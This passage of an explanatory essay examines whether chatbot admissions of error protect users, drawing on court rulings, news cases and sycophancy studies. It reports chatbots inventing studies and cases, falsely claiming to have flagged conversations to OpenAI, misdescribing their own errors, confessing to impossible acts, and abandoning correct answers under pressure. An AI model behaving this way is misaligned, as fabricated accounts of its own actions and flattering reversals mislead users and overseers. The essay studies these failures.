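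### Whether a warning makes reliance unreasonable in law

A company might post a warning mainly to protect itself. That protection depends partly on whether a court thinks a warned user should have known better, and two early rulings suggest different answers.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had booked a flight after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot on the airline's website, customers could pay full fare and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out claims after travel. The passenger sued for negligent misrepresentation, which requires reasonable reliance on the false statement. The tribunal in British Columbia found the reliance reasonable and noted that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal did not discuss any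 warning about chatbot errors, but it did not treat the link to the correct policy as enough to make the passenger's reliance unreasonable.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in the US state of Georgia, a journalist had asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit and received an invented account in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the account as fact. The court based that conclusion partly on OpenAI's warnings about errors and partly on the journalist's conduct, since he doubted the story, soon established that it was false and never published it. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he could recover damages.

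The two rulings can be reconciled because their facts differ. The Air Canada passenger believed the chatbot, acted on its answer and lost money. In the Georgia case, nobody had relied on the false statement, and the person suing was its subject rather than the user who read it. The Georgia court considered warnings in deciding how a reader would understand the statement. It did not have to decide whether a warning would defeat a claim by a user who believed a false statement and came to harm. Neither decision binds other courts.

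If a court infers from a notice that users were on their guard, it assumes an effect that Spearing and colleagues did not find. Judges may reply that a reasonable person heeds warnings, but hardly anyone meets that standard, so applying it leaves the person least able to detect a false answer to bear the loss.

Courts expect more of professionals. Blanchard and colleagues note that judges in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents with fabricated citations, treating the fault as the lawyer's failure to check. By May 2026, one public database had listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucination in legal proceedings worldwide. Many involve people representing themselves, but others involve lawyers, who have a duty to check, access to legal databases and good reason to know about the problem.

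Blanchard and colleagues point out that organisations that post disclaimers usually advertise their chatbots too, and that the advertising can undo any suspicion the disclaimers create. Advertising can also lead to penalties. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for claiming in its marketing, without evidence, that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer.

On this reasoning, the warfarin patient would probably have a stronger claim if the false answer came from their own pharmacy's chatbot than from ChatGPT. A customer has good reason to expect a pharmacy to know about drug interactions, and small print under the answer does little to change that expectation.

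## What an admission would have to do to protect the user

Suppose the warfarin patient, still undecided about the ibuprofen, asks the chatbot whether the 2019 trial exists. The chatbot replies: "I'm sorry. There was no such trial. Ibuprofen does raise the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. I mixed it up with research on paracetamol. From now on I'll cite only studies I have checked."

An admission is a statement by the model that a claim it made earlier was false or invented. Only the second sentence of this reply is an admission. The patient has different grounds for believing each part of the reply, even though the other sentences often accompany an admission and are easily mistaken for part of it.

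| Part | In the reply | How the patient could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apology | "I'm sorry." | There is nothing to check |
| Admission | "There was no such trial." | Search for the trial, though not finding it proves little |
| Correction | "Ibuprofen does raise the risk of bleeding." | Read the leaflet or ask a pharmacist |
| Explanation | "I mixed it up with research on paracetamol." | They can't |
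| Promise | "I'll cite only studies I have checked." | Look up the sources in later answers |

A real reply can combine an admission with a new claim. In *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?*, Davis (2023) describes asking ChatGPT in January 2023 whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles, a subject Davis had studied for years. ChatGPT cited a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in which tweeted articles had 9% more citations. Davis couldn't find the study in twenty minutes of searching, and a news editor at *Science* hadn't heard of it. When Davis asked for the source, ChatGPT replied, "I apologize, I made a mistake, I cannot find any study" by the AAAS on the subject, and added that other studies existed.

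That reply contains an apology, an admission and a vague correction, but it doesn't withdraw the 9% figure or the claim that tweets increase citations. When Davis asked how the mistake had happened, ChatGPT's explanation was that its training data ended in 2021. As Davis objects, this doesn't explain where the nonexistent study came from. Old data could make a model miss a recent study, but not invent one. The explanation also described ChatGPT as "mistaken about the source of the study", which implies that the study exists and somebody else did it. A reader who believed the admission might have started looking for the study again.

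Research on chatbot apologies can also fail to separate the parts of an admission. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, had 162 people compare chatbot responses that each contained an error, an apology and a resolution. The apologies were rote, empathic or explanatory. Such an experiment can show which apology people prefer, but the one they prefer may leave them just as misinformed.

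### Five conditions

It is tempting to think that a chatbot's inventions are harmless as long as it owns up to them. For an admission to protect the user fully, five things have to be true:

1. The admission comes before the user acts on the false claim.
2. The model admits error when the claim was false, and not when it was true.
3. The admission identifies which claims were false.
4. What the model says next is true.
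5. The user drops the false belief, and trusts later claims no more than they deserve.

Any of these could fail for the warfarin patient. The admission could come the next morning, after the patient has taken two tablets. The chatbot could withdraw a sound warning only because the patient questioned it. It could concede that "some details" were wrong without saying whether it meant the trial or the drug's safety. It could recommend naproxen, a painkiller of the same type that also raises the risk of bleeding. Or the patient could be so impressed by the chatbot's candour that they believe whatever it says next.

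The failures add up. If each condition held in 80% of the cases where the ones before it held, all five would hold in

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

of cases. The 80% is only an illustration, and protection isn't all or nothing. An admission that comes too late for the first tablet may still prevent the second.

Still, admissions have several advantages. Getting one may take a single short question, and the reply arrives in seconds, even when the pharmacy is shut. It appears right below the error, so the user doesn't have to open a link, which most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never did. Unlike the notice under every answer, it can address a particular claim. People also listen to chatbots that contradict them. The chatbot in Rani and colleagues' study usually changed the minds of people who were wrong about the news, though it was arguing against their errors rather than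 its own.

An admission doesn't have to be very reliable to be useful. Suppose the patient is 99.5% sure that the chatbot's "yes, that's safe" is true, and needs to be 99% sure before taking the tablet. If the chatbot is ten times as likely to back down from a false claim as from a true one, then seeing it back down should lower the patient's confidence to about 95%. Waiting for the pharmacist is then the better choice, even though the original answer is still probably true.

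### Two meetings with nobody

Bond's NPR article *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT made two admissions about the same story. Micky Small, a 53-year-old screenwriter in southern California, had been using ChatGPT to outline screenplays. In the spring of 2025, it began telling her that it had been with her through many lifetimes. Small says she never asked for role play and at first thought the idea was crazy. She repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether what it wrote was real, and it did not retract its claims.

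Soon Small was spending more than ten hours a day talking to ChatGPT, which had named itself Solara. It told her about a soulmate she had known in 87 previous lives, and said they would meet just before sunset on 27 April, on a bench in a nature preserve by the sea. Small went to look at the spot beforehand and couldn't find a bench. ChatGPT replied that it had got the location slightly wrong, and moved the meeting to a city beach a mile up the road.

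That evening, she waited by the lifeguard stand and kept checking in with the chatbot, which told her to be patient, but nobody came. Back in her car, she asked what had happened. The chatbot replied in ChatGPT's ordinary voice instead of Solara's. It wrote that if it had led her to expect something in real life, "that's actually not true", and it apologized.

Then, by Small's account, the Solara voice came back and told her that her soulmate hadn't been ready and that she had been brave to go. It later set a second meeting for 3:14 p.m. on 24 May at a Los Angeles bookstore. Small went and waited again. When she asked what was going on, the chatbot still claimed that her soulmate was coming. It made its second admission, "I didn't just break your heart once. I led you there twice," only after she confronted it.

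Each admission came after the trip it concerned, so neither met the first condition. Small had asked many times whether the story was real, and an honest answer to any of those questions would have been early enough to meet it.

The first admission came 27 days before the second trip, but it began with "if" and didn't identify which claims were false. Small could have read it as withdrawing the meeting, the soulmate or the whole history of past lives. In the messages that followed, the chatbot said the soulmate wasn't ready to meet Small, which implied that the soulmate existed. The admission also failed the fifth condition, because Small wasn't ready to give up the hopes the chatbot had raised.

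The missing bench is a less dramatic failure, but perhaps a more worrying one. ChatGPT admitted before the supposed meeting that the location was wrong and gave a new one, but nobody was going to be at either. The admission left the main falsehood, that someone would be there, uncorrected. It may even have made that falsehood more convincing, because correcting a detail of a plan usually implies that the plan is real.

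Small stopped believing the chatbot after the second admission. It is hard to tell how much the admission contributed, because by then she had also waited in two places where nobody came. The second admission was more explicit than the first but still theatrical. ChatGPT wrote of having lied "convincingly" and suggested that it was "just the voice that betrayed you". It would have been more useful for ChatGPT to tell her plainly that there was no soulmate and that it had no knowledge of past lives.

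This is one person's experience with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI criticised as too sycophantic and retired in February 2026. It shows ways an admission can fail, but not how often such failures occur.

### Essays the model had not read

Guinzburg (2025), in *Diabolus Ex Machina*, published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to link to in a letter to an agent. ChatGPT discussed the essays as if it had read them, but it quoted lines she hadn't written and claimed to have opened links that didn't work. *When The Oracle Lies*, which seems to describe the same conversation, says the chatbot repeatedly made false claims, defended itself and then made more. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought that about the only thing it got right came near the end, and he notes in *LLMs* that it called itself "careless and dishonest".

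She still intended to send the letter, so an admission at that point was probably early enough to protect her. But "careless and dishonest" judges the chatbot's character and, although it sounds frank, doesn't identify which comments on the essays were invented. "I can't open these links, so I haven't read any of the essays" would have been less striking, but it would have let her discard all the comments. Marcus argues that the description was also inaccurate, because a language model has no intentions and so can't be dishonest. He thinks the model probably just wasn't reading the links, and that a model that could read them might have done better.

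Guinzburg was also unusually well placed to catch these errors because she had written the essays herself. Someone asking for the same help with another person's essays would have had much more trouble telling a real quotation from an invented one.

### Why another fabrication can follow

An admission doesn't give the model the information it was missing. In *Misconceptions about large language models*, a series of posts from ChatGPT's early days, Willison describes people pasting in web addresses and asking for summaries, although ChatGPT couldn't open web pages at the time. If ChatGPT had admitted inventing a summary, it still couldn't have read the page. If the user had then asked for a proper summary, ChatGPT would again have had nothing to base it on.

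The conversation also makes the model more likely to give another answer. A language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including the user's complaint. People who are told they are wrong commonly apologise and try again, so the text a model learned from contains many examples of this pattern. Trying again requires a new answer, and the model needs a source for it.

Telling a model that its answer is wrong usually does little to help it find the right one. DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July as Kalai's birthday. If Kalai had replied that this was wrong, he would have ruled out only one date, and a model with no other clue would have had a 1 in 364 chance of guessing correctly instead of 1 in 365. The same is true of book titles, legal cases and web addresses, which have even more possible wrong answers.

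If a chatbot admits that its answer to a yes-or-no question was wrong, only the other answer is left, but this helps the user only if the first answer really was wrong. Erdal's (2025) master's thesis at Radboud University, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, recounts a test in which the researchers Pütz and Esposito asked a chatbot whether 9791 is a prime number. It wrongly answered no. When they asked if it was sure, it apologised and changed its answer to yes. When they asked again, it apologised again and went back to no. The second answer was right only by luck, because the follow-up questions contained no information about the number.

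A chatbot can break the pattern by getting new information, for example by actually opening a web page or running a calculation. Many current chatbots can do both, so a challenge today may lead to a real check. The chatbot can also stop after the admission. "That trial doesn't exist, and I don't know whether the combination is safe" contains no replacement that could be false. Because this reply is an admission followed by a refusal, a model that readily refuses when it lacks knowledge should produce it more easily. But training on users' satisfaction would favour adding another guess, just as it discourages other refusals.

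### What followed when users objected

Erdal searched WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Cheng and colleagues also used, for cases in which real users challenged an evident error and then had to challenge the chatbot again. Erdal first narrowed about 990,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 to the roughly 98,000 that were in English, had at least six turns, contained no computer code and had few toxic messages. Through searches and manual reading, Erdal then found 24 relevant conversations and analysed six of them closely in the thesis.

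| What the user wanted | What followed the objections | Who supplied the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A description of an asteroid | An apology and the right catalogue number | The user |
| A paragraph on a Canadian court case | Two apologies, each with a new false account | The user |
| The title and words of a hymn | Two more wrong titles, then a rejection of the right one; later, more wrong lyrics | The user |
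| A passage from the ancient Greek writer Pausanias | The same link again, with a longer version of an invented quotation | Nobody, though the user had the real page |
| A laptop maker's support page | Two more dead links | Nobody |
| A download link for an iPad | More fake links, then a confession | Nobody |

On the disputed points, the chatbot never gave a right answer that the user hadn't already supplied. The court case shows how little an apology can change. The real Nancy B. was a lucid woman who won the right to have her respirator disconnected. ChatGPT described her in a first conversation as a victim of forced sterilisation, and in a second as a 17-year-old whose parents refused blood transfusions. When the user objected that the case was about withdrawing care, ChatGPT apologised and described a woman in a vegetative state whose husband wanted to let her die. When the user objected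 that Nancy B. had made the choice herself, ChatGPT agreed, then wrote that she had been in a coma and unable to decide.

The user finally pasted in 175 words of accurate text, which ChatGPT paraphrased correctly. But in its next paragraph, ChatGPT wrote that Nancy B.'s parents disagreed with her decision, although the pasted text said that her family had come to accept it. So an old error can return even when the right information is in the conversation, and a user who relaxes after a good correction may miss it.

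These conversations can't show how often a correction fails, because Erdal found 19 of the 24 by searching for two consecutive replies with an apology near the start of each. If ChatGPT had corrected itself properly after the first objection, the user would usually have had no reason to object again, and the search would have missed the conversation. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also old, but the pattern continued after 2023. *Bluffing to please* (2025), a post on a University of Vermont blog, describes a long exchange about whether wild bison once lived in Vermont, in which ChatGPT kept apologising and changing its account whenever the user said it was wrong.

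Someone asking for advice may be in a worse position than the people in Erdal's study, who could see that the replacement was wrong because they knew the hymn or had clicked on the link. If the warfarin patient objects to one fabricated trial and gets another, they have no obvious reason to object again, and the conversation would look like a successful correction.

#### Explanations that fit the question

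In Erdal's account, the chatbot's replies tend to mirror the way the user treats the error, a pattern the thesis calls "performative accountability". The person asking about the asteroid wanted to know whether ChatGPT had hallucinated. It replied that the wrong number was "not a hallucination but rather an error in the information provided". Pressed on where the information came from, it replied that there had been no specific source and that it might have mixed up two asteroids. The person trying to download software asked whether ChatGPT had made up the websites, and got a cheerful confession: "You got me there!" (That user had begun by instructing the chatbot to make up answers when it didn't know them, so the confession is less surprising than it looks.)

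When users don't complain, they may get no admission. After the false claim about Nancy B.'s parents, the user only asked for a version that didn't mention the family. ChatGPT removed the claim without acknowledging that it was false. Anyone who had copied the earlier paragraph would not have learned of the error from the new one.

A chatbot's explanation of its error can itself harm the user. After three dead links to the laptop page, ChatGPT wrote, "It seems like the link may have changed since I last checked." As Erdal points out, it had never checked. The explanation implies that the invented address was once real, which gives the user a reason to trust the next one. A chatbot that told the warfarin patient it had been "going by older guidance" would have the same effect, because the patient would reasonably assume it was now going by newer guidance.

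### Whether an empty apology can still inform

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that a chatbot's apology isn't a real apology. Even if they are right, something in the reply might still protect the user, because only some of their premises concern what the user can learn.

Magnus and colleagues start from the philosopher Nick Smith's idea of a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features, among them acknowledging the facts, accepting responsibility, regretting the harm and committing to reform. Magnus and colleagues compare a chatbot's apology to the recorded message a bank plays to customers on hold. The chatbot's apology is longer and more varied, but it has hardly any more of the twelve features. They accept that this doesn't prove their case, since Smith treats the list as an ideal and many real apologies don't meet it.

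The second premise is that apologising takes a kind of agency that chatbots lack. An apology is an act performed with words, like an umpire's call, and it requires the speaker to have certain attitudes about themselves. Magnus and colleagues doubt that chatbots have beliefs at all. Even if they do, learning to produce the word "I" from other people's sentences doesn't give a chatbot beliefs about itself. Someone who hears "I am angry" learns that the speaker is angry, but doesn't become angry as a result. This premise is disputable, and Magnus and colleagues cite philosophers who think language models have something like beliefs.

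Magnus and colleagues also try to answer the objection that users can treat the output as an apology in a useful game of make-believe. People can find a star by looking up from Orion's belt without believing in a giant hunter in the sky. Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that pretending a chatbot makes assertions can work the same way, because the pretence directs the user's attention to facts about the world. But they argue that pretending it is sorry only leads to further pretence about the chatbot.

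The fourth premise is that an apology repairs a relationship between two parties who can hold each other responsible. The one who apologises must be able to change on purpose, and the other must be able to rely on them to do so. Chatbots can't commit to changing, according to Magnus and colleagues, and many lose all record of a conversation once the user closes it.

Finally, chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint has any basis. In one of the paper's examples, a user opened a new conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by claiming that a wrong answer from it "the other day" had cost them $130, without saying what the question had been. Copilot replied, "I'm really sorry to hear that", and offered to provide the correct information this time if the user would name the topic.

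#### Which premises matter for protection

The last premise matters most because it directly challenges the second of the five conditions. If a chatbot apologises equally often for true and false answers, its apology is no evidence of an error.

The premises about beliefs and moral agency mainly concern whether the chatbot has the standing to apologise, but an admission can protect the user without that standing. A recorded announcement that a batch of tablets has the wrong dose on the label protects people who hear it in time, even though the recording feels no remorse. A doctor's sincere shame about a mistake doesn't protect the patient if the doctor describes the wrong mistake.

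The make-believe premise even supports admissions, if they are separated from apologies. "There was no such trial" is a claim about the world, so it is among the statements that Magnus and colleagues are willing to let users treat as assertions. Their argument does undermine "I'm sorry", but the warfarin patient does not need an apology.

Some of Smith's features do matter for protection, though not for the reason he lists them. Acknowledging the facts, and not apologising for a small wrong while passing over a larger one, are close to the third condition. In Small's case, ChatGPT corrected the location but passed over the larger falsehood. In another of the paper's examples, a chatbot running on Meta's Llama model came closer to meeting the condition. It had given copyright and neutrality as its reasons for not providing links. When the user pressed it, it replied that it shouldn't have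 made either claim, which identified the bad claims exactly. But it then gave a new reason, that its training data contained no web addresses, which is doubtful given how many appear in text from the web.

Moral agency also matters indirectly, because people who apologise sincerely often take more care afterwards, and others have learned to treat remorse as a sign of better behaviour to come. A chatbot's remorseful wording gives no such assurance by itself. If Magnus and colleagues are right, the patient who relies on "I'll cite only studies I have checked" is trusting a commitment the chatbot can't make. Its developer could still make the promise come true, without the chatbot feeling any remorse, by building it to check studies before citing them.

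Magnus and colleagues concede much of this. They allow that a more capable chatbot's apologies could convey something about the world if they grew stronger with the seriousness of the mistake, and if the chatbot refused to apologise when it had done nothing wrong. They also imagine chatbots that credibly signal that they will avoid similar errors, or that discourage people from relying on them for tasks they can't do reliably. Such a chatbot would still feel no remorse, but its apologies would be evidence that it had made a mistake. Copilot's reply about the $130 was not evidence of this, since Copilot would presumably have apologised just as much if its earlier answer had been right.

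## Whether the model's admission is true

When the warfarin patient asks whether the 2019 trial exists and the chatbot retracts its claim, the retraction is evidence that the trial doesn't exist only if the chatbot would not have retracted a claim about a real trial.

Bayes' rule applies to admissions as it does to hedges. Suppose the user challenges every answer from the model that gave 88 answers, 18 of them false. The model admits error for 90% of the false answers and 45% of the true ones.

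| | Model withdraws the answer | Model stands by it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 false answers | 16.2 | 1.8 |
| 70 true answers | 31.5 | 38.5 |
| Share that are false | 34% | 4% |

This model admits that nearly all its false answers are wrong, but two-thirds of the answers it withdraws are true. Although it is twice as likely to withdraw a false answer as a true one, it gives far more true answers than false ones. An admission therefore raises the chance that an answer was false from 20% to only 34%.

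The user learns more when this model defends an answer than when it withdraws one, since only 4% of the answers it defends are false. But challenging it is a bad way to get right answers. If all 88 questions had yes-or-no answers, so that each withdrawal reversed the answer, a user who challenged every answer and believed the result would end up with about 55 right answers instead of 70.

### Vouching for an invented case

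A model may also deny an error it has made. The best-known example comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury lawsuit that the airline argued was filed too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for rulings that would get around the deadline. It invented several, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and his firm cited them in court.

Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) states that Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and that he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

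It is less clear that this reply misled him. In May 2023, Schwartz implied that ChatGPT had reassured him before he gave the cases to the court. In June, he wrote that he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, when he was already suspicious, and that the false assurance confirmed his suspicion. Castel held that the change in his account damaged Schwartz's credibility, and imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm. The case is therefore poor evidence that a user believed in invented cases because ChatGPT confirmed them, although it is good evidence that ChatGPT did confirm them.

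Schwartz had another warning anyway. He had looked for *Varghese* himself and couldn't find it. "Maybe it's unpublished," he remembered thinking.

ChatGPT could not look anything up in those databases, so it had to answer "Is Varghese a real case" from the same learned patterns that had produced the case, in a conversation that already treated the case as real. The 4% in the table above depends on the model withdrawing most of its false answers. If a model defends all its answers, its defence of one is no evidence that the answer is true.

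### A confession to something impossible

In April 2026, The Intercept reported that Paul Heaton, who directs criminal justice research at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, had tried to get a false confession from ChatGPT. He accused it of hacking his email and texting his contacts, which it could not have done. He used the Reid technique, an interrogation method that is common among American police and notorious for producing false confessions.

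Heaton first told ChatGPT that things would go better for it if it admitted what it had done, but it kept replying, correctly, that it couldn't have done it. Then he lied, as American police are allowed to do when questioning suspects. He claimed that a real OpenAI employee, whom he named, had told him about a flaw in the code that let ChatGPT into his email. ChatGPT still treated the accusation as impossible, but replied that it couldn't disprove his claim. Finally, Heaton drafted a confession and adjusted the wording until ChatGPT endorsed it. The final version stated that "OpenAI's investigation" had traced the messages to a system linked to the chat, and added, "I accept this conclusion".

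There had been no investigation, and the whole story came from Heaton. ChatGPT's reply was less foolish than it looks, because it would have been reasonable to accept the company's findings about its own software if they had existed. A user who suspects a chatbot of something and supplies the details while questioning it can easily mistake their own story for independent confirmation.

This was one person's experiment, and he kept trying until something worked, so it doesn't show how easily ChatGPT confesses. ChatGPT didn't confess when he simply accused it, whereas Copilot apologised at once for the $130 that a user claimed to have lost.

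### Confessions that contain new inventions

Allan Brooks, the Canadian who believed he had made a mathematical breakthrough, talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over about three weeks. When he realised that it had been reinforcing his delusions, he wanted OpenAI to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and later said it had submitted "multiple critical flags".

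Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the entire conversation and published an analysis in 2025. Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025) reports that ChatGPT was so insistent that Adler began to wonder whether it had gained this ability since he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not.

Brooks was suspicious enough to ask for proof. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that ChatGPT said the conversation had automatically set off an internal moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. Both claims were false. Brooks was right to ask for proof, but he could only ask ChatGPT, which made that up too.

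Someone who believes that a chatbot has already reported itself may not report it themselves. Brooks did contact OpenAI's support staff, and Adler says he received mostly generic replies, including advice about personalisation settings. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

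The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* describes Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he began discussing with it the theory that the world is a computer simulation. ChatGPT eventually told him that it had manipulated him and twelve other people. It had no access to other people's conversations, so it could not have counted how many people it had manipulated.

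People usually believe confessions because few would falsely admit to something that could ruin their reputation or send them to prison. A chatbot faces neither risk, so a more damning admission is not more likely to be true. The chatbot may have produced it because it fits a conversation that has become dramatic.

### How often models abandon right answers

These conversations show that each failure can happen. Researchers measure how common the failures are by asking the model questions with known answers, challenging its answers and counting how many it changes.

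Early studies found that models' admissions were unreliable. Artificial Ideas' *For chatting with ai* describes a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, in which Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the researchers challenged its right answers. Even if it had also admitted every real mistake, an admission would have raised the probability that an answer was wrong only from 20% to 21% in the 88-answer example. In another 2023 experiment, Laban and colleagues found that asking models "Are you sure?" was enough to make them change their answers and lowered their accuracy.

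Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, all at least a generation out of date by then. The models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of the verdicts, and telling the model that the opposite was true changed 15 to 34%. When contradicted, the models went from right to wrong on 19.4% of reviews and from wrong to right on 6.1%.

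Those two figures imply that accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points, but Jittham reports an average fall of 6.3, so the two figures and the average can't all be exact. Either way, backing down was not evidence that the first answer was wrong. If the two figures are right, the models abandoned about 32% of their right answers and 15% of their wrong ones, so backing down was a sign that the first answer was right. If the average is right, they abandoned about a quarter of each, so backing down didn't indicate whether the first answer was right.

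More recent models change their answers under disagreement less often, and some are much more selective about when they do. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) measured how often models reversed a yes-or-no decision when told that an expert disagreed. The last column of the table applies each model's rates from one condition to the example in which 18 of 88 answers are false.

| Model | Reversed right answers | Reversed wrong answers | Chance that a reversed answer was false |
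| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 12.6% | 22.2% | 31% |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.1% | 16.0% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.4% | 13.0% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.4% | 14.8% | 74% |

An admission from the last model would be worth far more than one from the first. But these models got about 90% of the decisions right, leaving few wrong ones to study. Judging from the percentages, Claude Opus 4.8 gave about 27 wrong answers and reversed four of them, so a few different decisions could change its ranking considerably.

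All four models also stood by most of their wrong answers. When Claude Opus 4.8 defends an answer after a challenge, the chance that the answer is false falls only from 20% to 18%, so hearing "Yes, I'm sure" gives a patient almost no extra reason to trust it.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports about 760,000 tests on eleven leading models. One model worked through a problem again and corrected its answer, while another dropped right answers without showing any work. The models that changed their answers most when a user asserted the opposite were not generally those that changed them most when a user only expressed doubt. A single score for how often a model changes its answer would hide these differences.

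Pushback can also do more good than harm. In SycEval, a test by Fanous and colleagues in mathematics and medicine, models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, mostly from wrong to right, according to *PARROT* (2025). That test used increasingly strong rebuttals, which may contain information that "Are you sure?" does not.

#### The user who is likely to object

These experiments challenge both right and wrong answers, but users choose which answers to challenge. If a user objects mainly to false answers, the model's admission is more likely to be true, because the user's suspicion was already reasonable. This advantage disappears for people who can't tell false answers from true ones. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, point out that someone who doubts a right answer is also least likely to notice that the retraction is wrong.

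A single objection from a patient may be enough to change a model's diagnosis. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), simulated patients objected to a model's diagnosis for three turns. Claude Sonnet 5 made 70.5% of the changes to its leading diagnosis right after the first objection. Repeated objections mattered more with Gemma-3-27B, which had changed its diagnosis in 38.4% of cases after one objection and in 71.0% after three.

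### What makes a model's second thoughts better

Models correct themselves better if they can work through the question again. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave four small, freely available models multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, then objected: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Each reply was limited to either 96 or 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model had to give its final answer.

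With short replies, the model Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers when challenged and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With long replies, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. Its d′, a measure of how well it distinguished its wrong answers from its right ones, rose from about 0.2 to 0.9 if corrections count as hits and abandoned right answers as false alarms. After the challenge, its accuracy increased by 5.7 percentage points with long replies but did not change significantly with short ones.

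The opening of a reply was a poor guide to the rest of it. Another of the models, OLMo-2 7B, began 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. It had answered 59% of the questions correctly, so even if it conceded every time it was wrong, it must also have conceded about two-thirds of the time when it was right. An opening concession therefore raised the chance that the original answer was wrong from 41% to 51% at most. A user who stops reading there may drop a correct answer that the model goes on to defend.

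Lee also derives a rule for when a challenge helps. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons, the change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Challenging a model makes its answers more accurate overall only if *c*/*k* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's accuracy before the challenge, *c* is the chance that it corrects a wrong answer, and *k* is the chance that it abandons a right one. A model that is right half the time improves if it is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. At 80% accuracy, it must be more than four times as likely, and at 99.5%, more than 199 times. So if a chatbot is nearly always right about common drugs, a patient who gets it to change its answer should usually not believe the new one, though the change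 is still a reason to ring the pharmacist.

Larger models seem to respond better when a user objects to an answer. Aamir and Bin Adil asked eight models trivia questions, then objected to their answers in twenty different wordings. They had predicted that objections would spoil more right answers than they corrected wrong ones, whatever the model's size. This was true of the smallest models, and at about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), objections spoiled three to five times as many answers as they corrected. The numbers were about equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model tested corrected more answers than it spoiled.

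#### Bringing something new to the conversation

More thought can expose an arithmetic error, but it probably can't settle whether a 2019 trial exists. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied short factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. An objection alone made the model waver on right answers but rarely led it to correct wrong ones. When the user supplied an answer, right or wrong, the model tended to adopt it.

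Tran tested ways to correct 81 wrong answers that one model had repeated when asked again. Several more requests corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75 to 95%, depending on the wording, but users can do this only if they already know the right answer.

A document can supply the answer instead. When Tran gave the model a sentence from a search, the model corrected 67 to 76% of these stubborn errors if the sentence contained the right answer, and at most 12% if it didn't (16% by another scoring method). After reading sentences without the answer, one of the models tested also abandoned up to 70% of its right answers.

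Medical questions show a similar pattern. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) used 746 questions on which a small model had given the same answer every time. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of these answers. When it also received documents with evidence against its answer, it changed 14.0% of the wrong answers and 4.2% of the right ones. With the same evidence and a neutral instruction, it changed 12.0% and 3.6%. The changes were therefore due mainly to the evidence. Because the model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, a change was some evidence that the original answer was wrong.

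The warfarin patient would therefore do better to paste the leaflet's section on other medicines into the chat than to ask "Are you sure?" The chatbot might still misread the section, but the patient would have the right text in front of them.

#### Why stubbornness isn't the answer

Making models less likely to change their answers could stop them from abandoning right ones, but it might also stop them from correcting wrong ones. Lee tried this by altering the internal activity of Qwen3-4B while it answered without reasoning. The strongest adjustment cut the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same.

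In signal detection terms, the adjustment changed the model's response bias (how readily it admits an error) but not its sensitivity (how well it distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones). *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) makes a related distinction between giving up a right answer when the user offers no new information and correcting a wrong one when the user supplies relevant evidence. Developers want models to give up fewer right answers and still correct wrong ones. A model that never admits an error would get a perfect score on a test that counts only abandoned right answers.

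### What models can recognise in their own answers

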